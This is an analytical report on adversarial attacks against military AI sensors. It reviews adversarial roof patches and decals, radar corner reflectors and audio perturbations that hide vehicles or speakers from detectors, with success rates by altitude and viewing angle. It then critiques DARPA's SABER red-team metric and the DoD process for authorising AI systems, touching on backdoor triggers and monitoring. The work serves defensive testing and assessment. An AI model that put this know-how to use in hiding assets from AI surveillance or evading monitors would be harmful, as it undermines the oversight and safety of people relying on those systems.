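Video systems often discard single-frame sightings as probable false alarms. The tracker in *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) discards any sequence of fewer than five consecutive frames. The system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) also confirms an event only after it has lasted several frames. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of producing a detection, a run of five detections would take more than ten years of continuous filming on average. RAND's tracking algorithm would have to accept isolated detections, along with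 the false alarms that such filters remove. It would also have to connect sightings about 45 metres apart if the vehicle is travelling at 30 miles an hour.

RAND's printed patches worked in far fewer than 99% of frames, so the results don't show that Red can hide a Jeep. But a commander can't use the share of frames in which an attack works to tell how long a vehicle will stay hidden. Testers need to record how long the detector misses the vehicle each time.

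### Reflectors in radar images

*Synthetic aperture radar* builds a detailed image by combining echoes that a moving sensor collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud, but people find its images hard to read, so using AI to interpret them is attractive. To test this use of AI, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on a public dataset that places images of ten types of military vehicle on larger radar backgrounds. They then simulated small metal *corner reflectors*, which bounce radar strongly back to the sensor and appear as bright spots.

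The detector's mAP was 57% on unaltered images and 32% with a reflector on each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its mAP rose to 56%. The team concludes that reflectors are a poor way to hide something, since bright spots also attract attention and may prompt Blue to send a camera.

The retraining result depends on Blue knowing about the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update takes hours and retraining personnel takes weeks, but they say the time needed to notice an attack is highly variable and depends on luck and spot checks. Attacks that hide something are especially hard to notice because they leave no alert to investigate. The asset might be gone before Blue has a reason to retrain. Zhang and colleagues also did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could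 obscure a scene completely.

More recent work suggests that carefully placed reflectors can be more effective. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker trying to fool a classifier without knowing the radar's viewing angle. Optimised arrangements of four reflectors fooled the classifier 69.1% of the time, against 7.4% for random arrangements with the same coverage. When the attacker knew the viewing angle, the rate rose to 99.2%. Some attacks also worked on models the attacker had not seen. Those designed using one substitute model fooled a different classifier 76.9% of the time, but those designed using other substitutes transferred less well.

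Lemeire and colleagues also disagree with RAND about how much the conspicuousness of reflectors matters. They argue that an attacker has less need for subtlety because people find radar images so hard to interpret. Which view is right probably depends on how a unit's analysts work. Reflectors give the position away if analysts inspect every cluster of bright spots, but they could work if analysts look only at what the classifier labels as a vehicle.

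All of these radar results come from simulations, and Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack physically. Their simulation leaves out radar shadows and repeated reflections between the vehicle and the reflectors. It also assumes that the attacker has good estimates of the radar's specifications and positions each reflector precisely, and that the vehicle does not move. Classification is also an easier task than the detection RAND tested, because a classifier receives an image already cropped around the vehicle.

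### Disguising a speaker's voice

For intercepted signals, Zhang and colleagues tested a model that identifies who is speaking. It averaged 82% accuracy on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. They compared an advanced attack, which adds noise too faint for a listener to notice, with three crude ways of degrading a recording.

| Change to the recording | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
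| Lower volume | 75% |
| Advanced attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate, the number of measurements per second in a digital recording, reduced the model's performance by 50 points, about four times the 12-point loss from the advanced attack. Even a reduction too small to hear lowered performance significantly. These results are the best support for RAND's argument that Red often has cheaper options than an attack designed specifically for AI.

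But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the advanced attack, which was designed to fool transcription software. The team confirmed that it can succeed against that software every time if Red knows the model completely and can feed it the altered file directly. When the team played the altered recording into a microphone and sent it by radio, the noise destroyed the effect. The noise also made unaltered recordings too poor for AI to transcribe, so Blue's system would have struggled even without an attack.

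Zhang and colleagues were more worried about audio than about cameras or radar. They cite a newer attack on speaker recognition that required no inside knowledge of the system and succeeded 70–100% of the time when played over the air, although the tests took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

Crude attacks are also easier to detect. When the team plotted the recordings by their main statistical features, the three kinds of crude change formed separate groups, but the advanced attack was much harder to distinguish. Blue could also train its model on several sampling rates. A force that measured only identification accuracy would defend against the crude attacks first and might miss the advanced one.

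### Combining sensors

*Sensor fusion* means combining the outputs of several sensors into one judgement. Zhang and colleagues expect it to make hiding much harder, because a printed pattern that fools a camera has no effect on a radar or a radio receiver. They tested the three types of sensor separately but not together, so their experiments don't show whether fusion has this effect.

The simplest method of fusion is a majority vote. Suppose each of three sensors has a 10% chance of missing the asset and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent. A majority vote misses the asset 2.8% of the time and gives a false alarm 0.7% of the time. If Blue instead acts when any sensor reports the asset, it misses only 0.1% of the time, but false alarms rise to 14%. An enemy with good decoys would prefer Blue to use the second rule. But majority voting can fail in RAND's own scenario,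 because Zhang and colleagues assume only that at least one kind of sensor picks up the asset. If the other two miss it, so does the majority vote.

RAND cites a car crash to show that sensors can fail together. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it deleted the record of her earlier positions, and whenever it classified her as "other" it treated her as stationary. By the time it classified her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

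Zhang and colleagues say that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, which would have defeated a majority vote. But the crash seems to show the danger of discarding an object's earlier positions more clearly than it shows that sensors can fail at the same time. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions when an object's classification changed, and federal investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision. The study recommends the same remedy for fusion, which is to keep a running model of the objects in a scene and match each new detection to it, however the object is currently labeled. In Blue's search, a vehicle classified as a truck from camera data and as a launcher from radar data would remain one object with a known path.

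### Assessing a particular system

Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to begin with how an AI system supports its mission and how well it has to perform. An assessor then has four questions to answer:

- Does Red want to interfere with this mission or system?
- What could Red plausibly do to influence the AI's outputs?
- What would that cost Red?
- What could Blue do to reduce the effect, and what would that cost Blue?

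These four questions cover most of the terms in the risk formula. Red's intentions and costs affect the likelihood of an attack, its options affect the chance of success, and the mission's requirements determine the consequence. A patch that hides a vehicle for nine minutes out of ten could be tolerable if Blue only needs to know which valley the vehicle is in, but it would be a serious problem if Blue had to follow the vehicle continuously before a strike. The study doesn't turn the answers into a score or set a limit on acceptable risk, so two assessors could give the same answers and still disagree about whether to use the system.

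The measurements are narrower than the study's main conclusion. The classification test used tiny pictures of dogs and ships, the Jeep trial used detectors not tuned for that desert, and the radar attack was simulated. Zhang and colleagues present their success rates as context, not as definitive. They left decoys for later work, remarking that Blue could use Red's decoys as training data. Retraining on them would help in a long campaign but would come too late in the first hours, when false alarms do the most harm.

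The exclusion of network access matters more, because the digital patches show what an attacker could achieve by editing images before they reach the model, with no altitude limit. Shutting the system down would be more destructive but obvious, whereas an altered image might deceive Blue for weeks. The attacker may not even need to enter the network. Smith and Ingram point out that developers often download models from public repositories, and that in early 2024 more than 100 models on one of them, Hugging Face, turned out to be malicious. The RAND study is good evidence that printed patches are hard to use from high altitude, but its finding that AI attacks pose less risk than academics imply does not extend to a force whose network or suppliers are easy to compromise.

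### Are low-flying drones protected too?

Small drones often fly well below 100 feet, where RAND's patches had at least some effect. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how success changes with altitude. They designed roof decals that an ordinary printer could reproduce and tested them in simulation against models that label every pixel of an image, a task called *segmentation*. An attack succeeded if the model lost the vehicle. With the camera almost directly overhead, one of these models gave the following results:

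| Simulated altitude | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

The steep fall at around 30 metres is close to RAND's 100 feet. With this model, a drone at 25 metres would be in the most dangerous part of the range. Across all altitudes, the attack's success rate also fell with viewing angle, from 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. A drone that approaches a vehicle from the side would see little of the roof, although an enemy could decorate the sides instead.

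The optimised decals barely affected detectors that draw boxes around objects. Shrestha and colleagues compared each one with an ordinary decal of the same size and found that the optimised pattern raised the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. Against one detector, the optimised decal succeeded 5.3% of the time and the ordinary one 4.9%. Without this comparison, a tester would have attributed the effect to the pattern, when most of it came from having any decal on the roof.

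They also photographed printed decals on two model vehicles, choosing distances that imitated the simulated altitudes. None of the 21 attempts at those distances succeeded, but an attack with a 13.3% success rate would still have a 5% chance of failing 21 times in a row, since (1 − 0.133)^21 ≈ 0.05. The experiment therefore can't rule out the 12.1% success rate simulated against the segmentation model. The only success came in one of two usable attempts at closer range, at an effective altitude below those simulated. Two attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but such low altitudes matter most for a small drone.

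Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report stronger effects than RAND did, on real cars and from above RAND's height limit. Printed patches on the cars' roofs cut a detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level when the cars were viewed from a building about 40 metres high, and to between 21% and 75% from a drone at about 60 metres. Their table of physical results cites a paper from 2022, so the measurements may be as old as RAND's. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, which was YOLOv3, a design from 2018.

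A patch can lower a detector's confidence without hiding the car. Suppose a detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5. If a patch leaves 75% of the score, the score falls to 0.68 and the detector still reports the car. If it leaves 21%, the score falls to 0.19 and the detector misses the car. Woo and Lee also found that in digital tests a random pattern on the roof reduced confidence by 29%, compared with 73% for the optimised pattern, so some of the effect on real cars may have come from covering the roof.

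The two 2026 papers report different levels of vulnerability in detectors, perhaps because they tested different detectors and patches and measured success differently, but neither supports treating 100 feet as a safe minimum. RAND's altitude result is useful for judging aircraft that watch from a distance, if the assessor converts it to pixels on the target. Altitude doesn't protect a drone that searches at 20 metres, whose safety depends on its particular model and viewing angle. A drone that descends from 100 metres may be better off than one that stays low, because it can find the vehicle before the patch starts to work, provided its software keeps the track during the descent. Neither paper includes a flight test of this, and a force would need one, with the complete drone and its tracking software, before relying on this advantage.

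## DARPA's programme to measure attacks on battlefield vehicles and drones

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has begun a programme of field tests in which a red team attacks complete robotic vehicles and drones. DARPA announced the programme, called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), on 29 January 2025 (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*). RAND's desert trial with a Jeep measured an attack's effect on a detector, but SABER is meant to measure the effect on the machine's task and combine it with the attack's time and cost in a single score.

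Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). DARPA's solicitation for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats those results as an upper bound on how effective attacks can be and leaves open whether attacks reach it in practice. Ordinary acceptance tests, by contrast, can understate the risk. Tests in normal conditions provide no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is active, according to *White paper* (2026), a study of how civilian research could help defence.

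### A vehicle, a drone and a red team

SABER lasts 24 months: four of preparation, nine of attacks on a ground vehicle, nine of attacks on a drone and two for writing up. The table combines details from the solicitation and from *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the slides that the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, showed to bidders.

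| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Task | Drive across country to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical and thermal cameras |
| Main measure | Average autonomous speed | Share of missions completed |
| Programme months | 5–13 | 14–22 |

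Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, a government team attacks with existing tools to establish a baseline. In the other three, it adds tools that contractors have built for SABER.

The red team can combine physical changes to the surroundings, attacks computed against AI models, hacking, and electronic warfare, which uses electromagnetic energy to interfere with sensors. Bastian told bidders that nobody had yet combined all four. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise AI red teams, mainly those that test generative AI, for focusing on flaws in individual models and overlooking the systems around them. Bastian makes the same criticism of military testing in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. SABER's red team may attack anything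 from the sensors to the computers that retrain the model.

RAND assumed that the enemy couldn't break into the network. SABER drops that assumption. Its red team starts without passwords, hidden access or the model's parameters, and has to obtain whatever access it needs. But an attack counts only if it works through the AI. The team may hack into the sensor data to mislead the steering, for example, but may not take over the steering directly. This rule makes sense for measuring the risk that the AI adds, but a vehicle could do very well in SABER and still be easy to stop by ordinary hacking.

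### What a loss of speed means

Speed and mission success are both mission metrics. The ground vehicle is probably RACER, an off-road vehicle from an earlier DARPA programme. A bidder called it that in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), and DARPA answered without correcting the name. ExecutiveGov reports that in one RACER trial, a dozen vehicles covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 miles an hour.

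If an attack cuts that to 4 miles an hour, a 10-mile trip takes two and a half hours instead of one. Bastian mentions resupply and casualty evacuation as uses for such machines. A wounded soldier could die because of the extra 90 minutes, though the delay may hardly matter to a unit waiting for spare parts.

An average can also hide how the loss occurred. If ten supply vehicles normally drive at 10 miles an hour and an attack stops one of them at the start, the average across vehicles falls to 9. It also falls to 9 if the attack slows every vehicle by a tenth. In the first case a tenth of the supplies don't arrive, while in the second they all arrive a few minutes late.

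Some dangerous failures might not reduce speed, at least at first. For example, a vehicle that fails to detect a ditch will not slow down for it before driving in. Bastian's slides include vehicle safety among the things an attack can affect, but the main measure is average speed.

### The formula

DARPA calls its score AI Red Team Effectiveness, which the solicitation shortens to ARTE and Bastian to *R*:

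*R* = 1 / (θP·*P* + θT·*T* + θC·*C*)

*P* is the machine's performance under attack, *N*, divided by its performance without an attack, *B*. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The three θs weight the terms by importance and sum to 1. Low values of *P*, *T* and *C* favour the attacker, and *R* rises as they fall. Since the bottom of the fraction is a weighted average of three numbers between 0 and 1, *R* can't be less than 1, and it has no upper limit.

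Take the vehicle that slows from 10 miles an hour to 4, so that *P* = 0.4. Let the attack use half the maximum time (*T* = 0.5) and 30% of the maximum cost (*C* = 0.3), and give the three terms weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Then

*R* = 1 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5

If a better attack slows the vehicle to 2 miles an hour for the same time and money, *P* falls to 0.2 and *R* rises to 1 / 0.3 = 3.33.

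DARPA wants *R* to exceed the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth. With a baseline of 2.5, the targets are 2.75, 3 and 3.5. Bastian labels the 20% figure a "metric" and the other two "goals", so perhaps only the 20% is a firm requirement. Halving the vehicle's remaining speed would raise *R* by about 33%, which is enough for the third experiment but not the fourth.

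The red team could also reach 3.5 without slowing the vehicle any further. The following invented attacks all use the same weights.

| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.50 |
| More damage | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.33 |
| Same damage, quicker and cheaper | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 3.51 |
| Less damage, very quick and cheap | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.64 |
| Same damage, slow and expensive | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.67 |
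| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The attack that does the least damage gets the highest score. Doing nothing scores 2, which is higher than the score for a slow, expensive attack that removes 60% of the vehicle's speed. DARPA would presumably not accept doing nothing as an entry, but the result shows that when a formula adds the three terms, savings in time and money can make up for having no effect. Readers given only *R* could not tell whether a 40% improvement came from more damage or from cheaper equipment.

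### Two contradictions in the slides

Bastian's slides describe 1/*R* as "a proxy measure for operational security risk", but 1/*R* falls as attacks improve. When the better attack slows the vehicle from 4 miles an hour to 2, 1/*R* drops from 0.4 to 0.3, so anyone who reads it as risk would conclude that the vehicle had become safer.

The solicitation gives the same formula without this claim. There, DARPA presents *R* as a measure of success in developing attacks, and in its answers to bidders as a measure that applies to the whole red team. The slide may have the fraction upside down. The inverse, 1/*R*, would be a reasonable proxy for security, since it is high when the machine keeps working and attacks are slow and expensive. *R* would more naturally be a proxy for risk, though a poor one, because it leaves out how likely an enemy is to attack and how serious a failure would be for the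 function concerned.

Bastian defines *N* and *B* as performance with and without an attack, but in the drone's row he enters the mission failure rate as *N* and the mission success rate as *B*. Suppose the drone completes 80% of its missions normally and 40% under attack. Dividing the success rate under attack by the normal success rate gives *P* = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Using the failure rate under attack instead gives 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. With no attack, this second method gives 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the attack would raise *P* from 0.25 to 0.75 and lower the red team's score. If every mission failed under attack, *P* would be 1.25.

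The solicitation resolves most of this. It defines *P* as a ratio of the same performance measure with and without the attack, lying between zero and one, and says the red team aims to reduce the drone's success rate. The row for the ground vehicle also suggests a harmless explanation. Its two entries, to maximise average speed and to minimise it, are the two sides' opposing aims rather than quantities to divide. "Failure rate" is probably the red team's aim in the same sense. DARPA has not published a worked calculation for the drone, so someone could still divide the wrong numbers.

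Even the correct ratio is reliable only after many missions. If the drone completes 16 of 20 missions without an attack and 8 of 20 with one, *P* is 0.5, but the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.89. With the weights, time and cost used above, *R* could then be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.9, a range too wide to detect a 10% or 20% improvement. The public plans don't state how many missions fit into a week-long experiment. Simulation could supply more trials, and *White paper* describes it as a far cheaper way to find such failures than field testing, but it would reintroduce some of the laboratory conditions that SABER is supposed to avoid.

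### Time and money as parts of risk

Most laboratory studies leave out what an attack costs the enemy. RAND asked about cost but had no way to score it, so DARPA's inclusion of time and cost is an advance. Both mainly affect likelihood in the risk formula. Only a few states can carry out an attack that needs a government laboratory, while almost anybody can carry out one that needs a printer. An enemy can also repeat a cheap attack against every vehicle in a convoy. Time matters because targets move, so an enemy who needs two days to prepare can't stop a column that passes in two hours.

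Adding *T* to the other terms doesn't capture the fact that an attack fails if it isn't ready when the vehicle comes. At a weight of 0.25, even the longest possible preparation adds only 0.25 to the denominator, so an attack that always arrives too late can still get a fairly high score. When risk is calculated as the product of likelihood, success and consequence, a zero for any of them makes the risk zero, and missing the deadline should have the same effect.

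*R* also depends on how DARPA scales *T* and *C*, which it will decide after the baseline experiment in each exercise. If the attack in the worked example takes 6 hours and the maximum is 12 hours, *T* is 0.5 and *R* is 2.5. Raising the maximum to 24 hours lowers *T* to 0.25 and raises *R* to 2.96, an 18% improvement with no change in the attack or the vehicle. DARPA therefore needs to keep the same maximum throughout an exercise, and *R* for the ground vehicle can't be compared with *R* for the drone.

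It's also unclear which costs belong in *C*. DARPA told bidders that their research costs would shape the metric and that the red team's computing would also count. But an enemy pays for research once. If an attack costs $2 million to develop and $5,000 to carry out, the average is $205,000 over 10 uses and $7,000 over 1,000. An enemy who steals or buys a finished method doesn't pay to develop it. Including American research costs could therefore make an attack look prohibitively expensive when it would be cheap for the next user.

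DARPA reimburses BAE Systems, one of the contractors, for its costs because the research was too uncertain to set a fixed price, according to the award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026).

A commander would learn more from the three terms in *R* than from *R* itself. The commander could compare a result such as "With six hours and $10,000, the red team cut the vehicle's speed to 4 miles an hour" with what intelligence officers know about a particular enemy. Several such results, for different amounts of time and money, would show how quickly the danger grows with the enemy's resources. DARPA says it designed the metric to show a range of trade-offs between the three terms, so the exercises should produce the necessary data.

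The formula does not include how stealthy an attack is, though DARPA plans to experiment with this. A person will supervise the machines during the tests and can stop a vehicle or take control if they notice it behaving oddly. An attack that nobody notices may work again the next day, so two attacks with the same *P*, *T* and *C* could differ greatly in the harm they do over a month.

### Who sets the weights?

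The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two attacks. For example, a slow, expensive attack might reduce the vehicle to 20% of its normal speed (*P* = 0.2, *T* = 0.8, *C* = 0.7), while a quick, cheap one might reduce it to 60% (*P* = 0.6, *T* = 0.2, *C* = 0.1).

| Weights for *P*, *T* and *C* | *R*, slow and expensive | *R*, quick and cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.11 | 2.67 |
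| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.23 | 1.96 |

Either set of weights could be right. A force facing a rich state with months to prepare should probably give most of the weight to performance, because time and money won't limit that enemy. A force fighting a militia has better reason to worry about attacks that take little time or money.

DARPA says that the weights depend on the operational setting and may change between the two exercises, but it doesn't say in the solicitation who will choose them. The government team will most likely do so, since it plans the exercises and evaluates the results. But the team also carries out the attacks, and *R* measures how well it does so. Nothing suggests that the team would choose weights to improve its own score, but publishing them before the first attack would remove the doubt.

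Units that expect to use the vehicles would be better placed to judge how much a loss of speed matters, and intelligence analysts to judge what an enemy has the resources to do. DARPA's intended partners include the Pentagon's office for operational testing and US Cyber Command, which could collect both kinds of judgement. Each exercise would still need more than one set of weights, because a vehicle that carries ammunition one day may carry casualties the next, and the two jobs call for different weights.

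### The red team's skill

A low *R* can mean that the machine is robust or that the red team is weak. DARPA is fairly open about this. Its solicitation says *R* "more directly measures the performance" of the government team, and the improvement targets depend on that reading. If *R* against an unchanged vehicle rises from 2.5 in the first experiment to 3.5 in the last, the vehicle is no more vulnerable than before. The red team has become better at exploiting it, and the first figure understated the danger.

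The same distinction matters for tests of generative AI. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when a red team's attack success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety, and when of how well an attack works. SABER's documents contain a clear claim to measure how well attacks work. The remark about 1/*R* is also a claim to measure a system's safety, but a doubtful one.

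The best attack a red team finds gives a lower bound on the damage an enemy with the same access, time and money could do. Laboratory results are more like an upper bound, so SABER could narrow the gap by raising the lower bound. How far it does so depends on whether the team is as good as the enemy. Traditional cyber red teams typically lack expertise in attacks on machine learning, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with AI, while specialists in those attacks may lack the operational skill of a state. SABER's mixed team is a sensible response. But Bastian notes that no organisation in the Pentagon has proper guidelines for certifying an AI red team, so outsiders cannot easily judge how good SABER's team is.

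Repeated experiments also make it hard to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of practice. Bastian hypothesises that a red team can assess a system more effectively with the new tools than without them. The plan is to compare a team using old tools in the first month with a team using new ones later, but by then the government team will also have spent months getting to know the vehicle. A second team that kept the old tools for all nine months would show how much of the improvement came from practice, but the published plan doesn't include one.

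The vehicle's circumstances may also change. Bastian's slides describe tests in increasingly difficult terrain. If rough ground slows the vehicle to 8 miles an hour before an attack, and the attack slows it to 4, then *P* = 0.5. Dividing by the old speed of 10 would give 0.4, which wrongly counts the effect of the terrain as part of the effect of the attack. Improving the machines' defences is not part of SABER, but the red team will share feedback with their developers. A developer who used it to fix a weakness would lower *R*, even if the attackers were as capable as before.

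DARPA also plans to vary attackers' access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. If everything else is held constant, the difference in *R* would show how much a force gains by keeping its model secret, an effect RAND tested only in a laboratory. *AI Integrity* recommends giving red teams every advantage in early rounds and then taking those advantages away. This finds the worst problems quickly, but people who have studied a model's parameters can't forget them, so in later trials with less access they would probably succeed more often than attackers who never had full access. DARPA would need new attackers for those trials.

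To compare two vehicles, a tester could give a red team the same number of days and the same budget to attack each one. A second team could then repeat the test with the vehicles in the opposite order. The vehicle that held up better against both teams would probably be the safer choice. Bastian hopes that SABER will eventually lead to a software agent that examines a system and recommends which techniques to try. Such a tool might make results depend less on who is in the team, though they would then depend on which techniques the tool can recommend.

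### Progress by the end of 2026

SABER started later than DARPA had planned. The agency extended the deadline for proposals from 6 May to 3 June 2025, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025), and had told bidders to expect a start in early November. The first known contracts began on 1 February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists 51 bids and a contract with Lockheed Martin worth up to $4.7 million that runs until 31 January 2028. BAE Systems received $3.9 million for the same period. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks and take part in field tests.

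If the 24 months began in February, the first experiment with the ground vehicle fell in June 2026, the second in August and the third in November. The fourth would follow in February 2027, and the drone exercise would run from March to November. DARPA has not confirmed these dates and appears not to have published any results by early December 2026. Contractors need the agency's permission to publish theirs, and the exercises are open only to people with secret clearances, so the values of *R* may never become public.

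A test result may also go out of date quickly. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that earlier autonomous ground vehicles often needed weeks of retraining, while RACER's software can be retrained rapidly. Rapid retraining helps a force fix a weakness before the enemy can exploit it again. But the model on a vehicle may then differ from the one the red team attacked a few months earlier, and testers would have to repeat at least part of the test before anyone relied on the old score.

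## How the US Department of Defense authorises AI systems for use

Before a unit in the US armed forces can use an AI system, an *authorising official* has to accept the system's cybersecurity risks and sign an authorisation to operate. The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (version 2, 14 July 2025) adapts this process to AI and gives advice on applying existing rules. Organisations can choose which of the guide's measures suit their systems, but they can't skip the authorisation.

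Suppose a headquarters wants to use the launcher detector from the opening example, which searches drone images and sends alerts to analysts. The steps below are the department's, but the details of the detector are invented.

### Rating the possible damage

The detector's owners first describe its mission and the types of information it handles, such as training photographs, live images and the positions of suspected launchers. They then rate the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The federal standard has three levels: low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm. The owners of a model that forecasts spare parts would follow the same steps and might reach quite different ratings.

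| Loss | Launcher detector | Spare-parts forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Moderate: the enemy learns which vehicles it recognises | Low: the enemy learns one depot's needs |
| Integrity | High: a missed launcher fires on troops | Moderate: trucks wait for parts |
| Availability | Moderate: analysts search without it | Low: clerks order by hand |

A system's military function affects the process at this step. If two systems use the same type of model and have the same technical weakness, the one whose failure would do more harm gets a higher rating and therefore more safeguards. But the scale is coarse, so a false launch report that could start a nuclear war and an undetected launcher that could kill a platoon might both be rated "high".

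Ratings can also become outdated when people find new uses for a system's output. The department recommends that owners review the output at least whenever they renew the authorisation, and the authorising official decides whether to change the rating. If the detector exchanges data with an outside system, such as an early-warning centre, its owners also need a written agreement describing the connection. The agreement partly addresses Saltini's worry about errors that spread, because an assessor can see where the alerts go, but it does not cover the harm that a false alert could do there.

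### From threats to controls

The ratings determine a starting list of *controls*, safeguards such as access limits, audit logs and checks for tampering. The Department of Defense adds tables that list the threats at each stage of an AI system's life and the controls for that stage. Most of the threats come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some controls apply to the model and others to the *infrastructure layer*, the computers and software that host it.

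The detector's developers would protect it from poisoned training data by recording where each photograph came from, restricting access to the training computers and checking the files for changes. The table for systems in use lists 23 threats, including evasion, theft of the model and flooding with *chaff data*, which is junk input meant to influence the output. The table gives the safeguards for all 23 in a single paragraph: configuration control, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring.

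Most of these safeguards keep intruders away from the detector, but none stops an enemy from fitting tubes to trucks. Monitoring would help most, since a jump from 59 to 207 alerts an hour would be hard to overlook. The department lists detecting chaff as one purpose of monitoring and warns that attackers may also send queries that make monitoring more expensive.

The guide never requires anyone to estimate the probability that an attack on the model will succeed. Its list of controls includes a general risk assessment, which could include such an estimate, but the guide gives no method for making one and sets no acceptable limit. Other defence guides do put numbers on likelihood. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, roof decals hid a vehicle from one model about 17 times as often at heights of 19–30 metres as at 50–63 metres. Under the guide, two drones with the same mission and information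 would get the same ratings and starting list of controls, even if one flew in the lower range and the other in the higher.

### The official's decision

The computers that host the detector's model need a full authorisation, but the model doesn't need its own. The team assesses the model's cybersecurity and adds the results to the computers' authorisation file. The file covers where the model came from, how developers trained it, which software components it contains, and what scans and tests found. The scans look mainly for known software flaws. A detector can pass them all and still mistake a truck with tubes for a launcher, because that weakness lies in what the model has learned.

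If the team can't apply a control, it records the deviation in the system's security plan. For example, the detector might run on a drone whose small processor can't handle constant monitoring. The team enters any remaining risk in a *plan of action and milestones*, a list of weaknesses and the steps for fixing them. The authorising official can then approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. An official who approves a system despite a serious flaw, or accepts the risk of not monitoring it at all, has to justify the decision in writing.

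Authorising officials are not responsible for how well a model performs, although the Department of Defense advises them to consider it. This division of work suits ordinary software better than it suits the detector. Decoys harm the mission by making the detector perform badly, so a security team could treat them as a problem for the performance testers, who may have tested the detector only in conditions where no enemy was trying to fool it.

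The department acknowledges that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance within department policy, so one command could approve the detector and another refuse it after reading the same file. Those different decisions would be sensible if the first command wanted to use the detector to find launchers and the second to aim at them. But if neither has written down a threshold, an outsider can't tell whether the decisions differ because of the missions or because one official is more cautious.

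The guide does not apply retroactively, but owners of existing systems should follow it when they upgrade a system, where feasible, and at the annual review of its controls. An older system should come under the guide within about a year, though its owner can decide that some measures don't fit. Adding a new model to approved computers usually doesn't require a new authorisation unless the official decides that the risk has changed. If a unit replaced a model that counts trucks with one that picks targets, this safeguard would work only if somebody told the official what the new model was for.

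### Why testing can't cover every breach

More testing would give the official better evidence, but the National Academies committee that advised the Air Force in 2023 concluded that testers can't check for every potential breach of an AI model. An attacker can reach the model through its training data, later retraining, open-source software, sensors or network connections. An attacker may also know of flaws in the open-source software that nobody else has found. An intruder who alters the test data can hide the conditions in which the model fails, so that the model passes the test.

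The committee found a similar limit in defences, which are designed for known attacks and don't work against novel ones. Testers can't try every possible backdoor trigger, so the system that monitors the model has to detect triggers that nobody has thought of. To test that system, the committee wanted testers to plant a backdoor of their own, activate it and check whether the system detects it.

The committee wanted first to keep attackers away from the model, so it recommended that the Air Force extend *zero trust*, which means continually checking the identity and permissions of every user and device, to all its AI systems. The Tailoring Guide leaves zero trust to other documents. Zero trust can confirm that an image came from the drone's camera, but not that the launcher in the image is real. The committee recognised that an enemy can still use camouflage and deception against a system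 with strong cyber defences, and it wanted red teams to look for such attacks.

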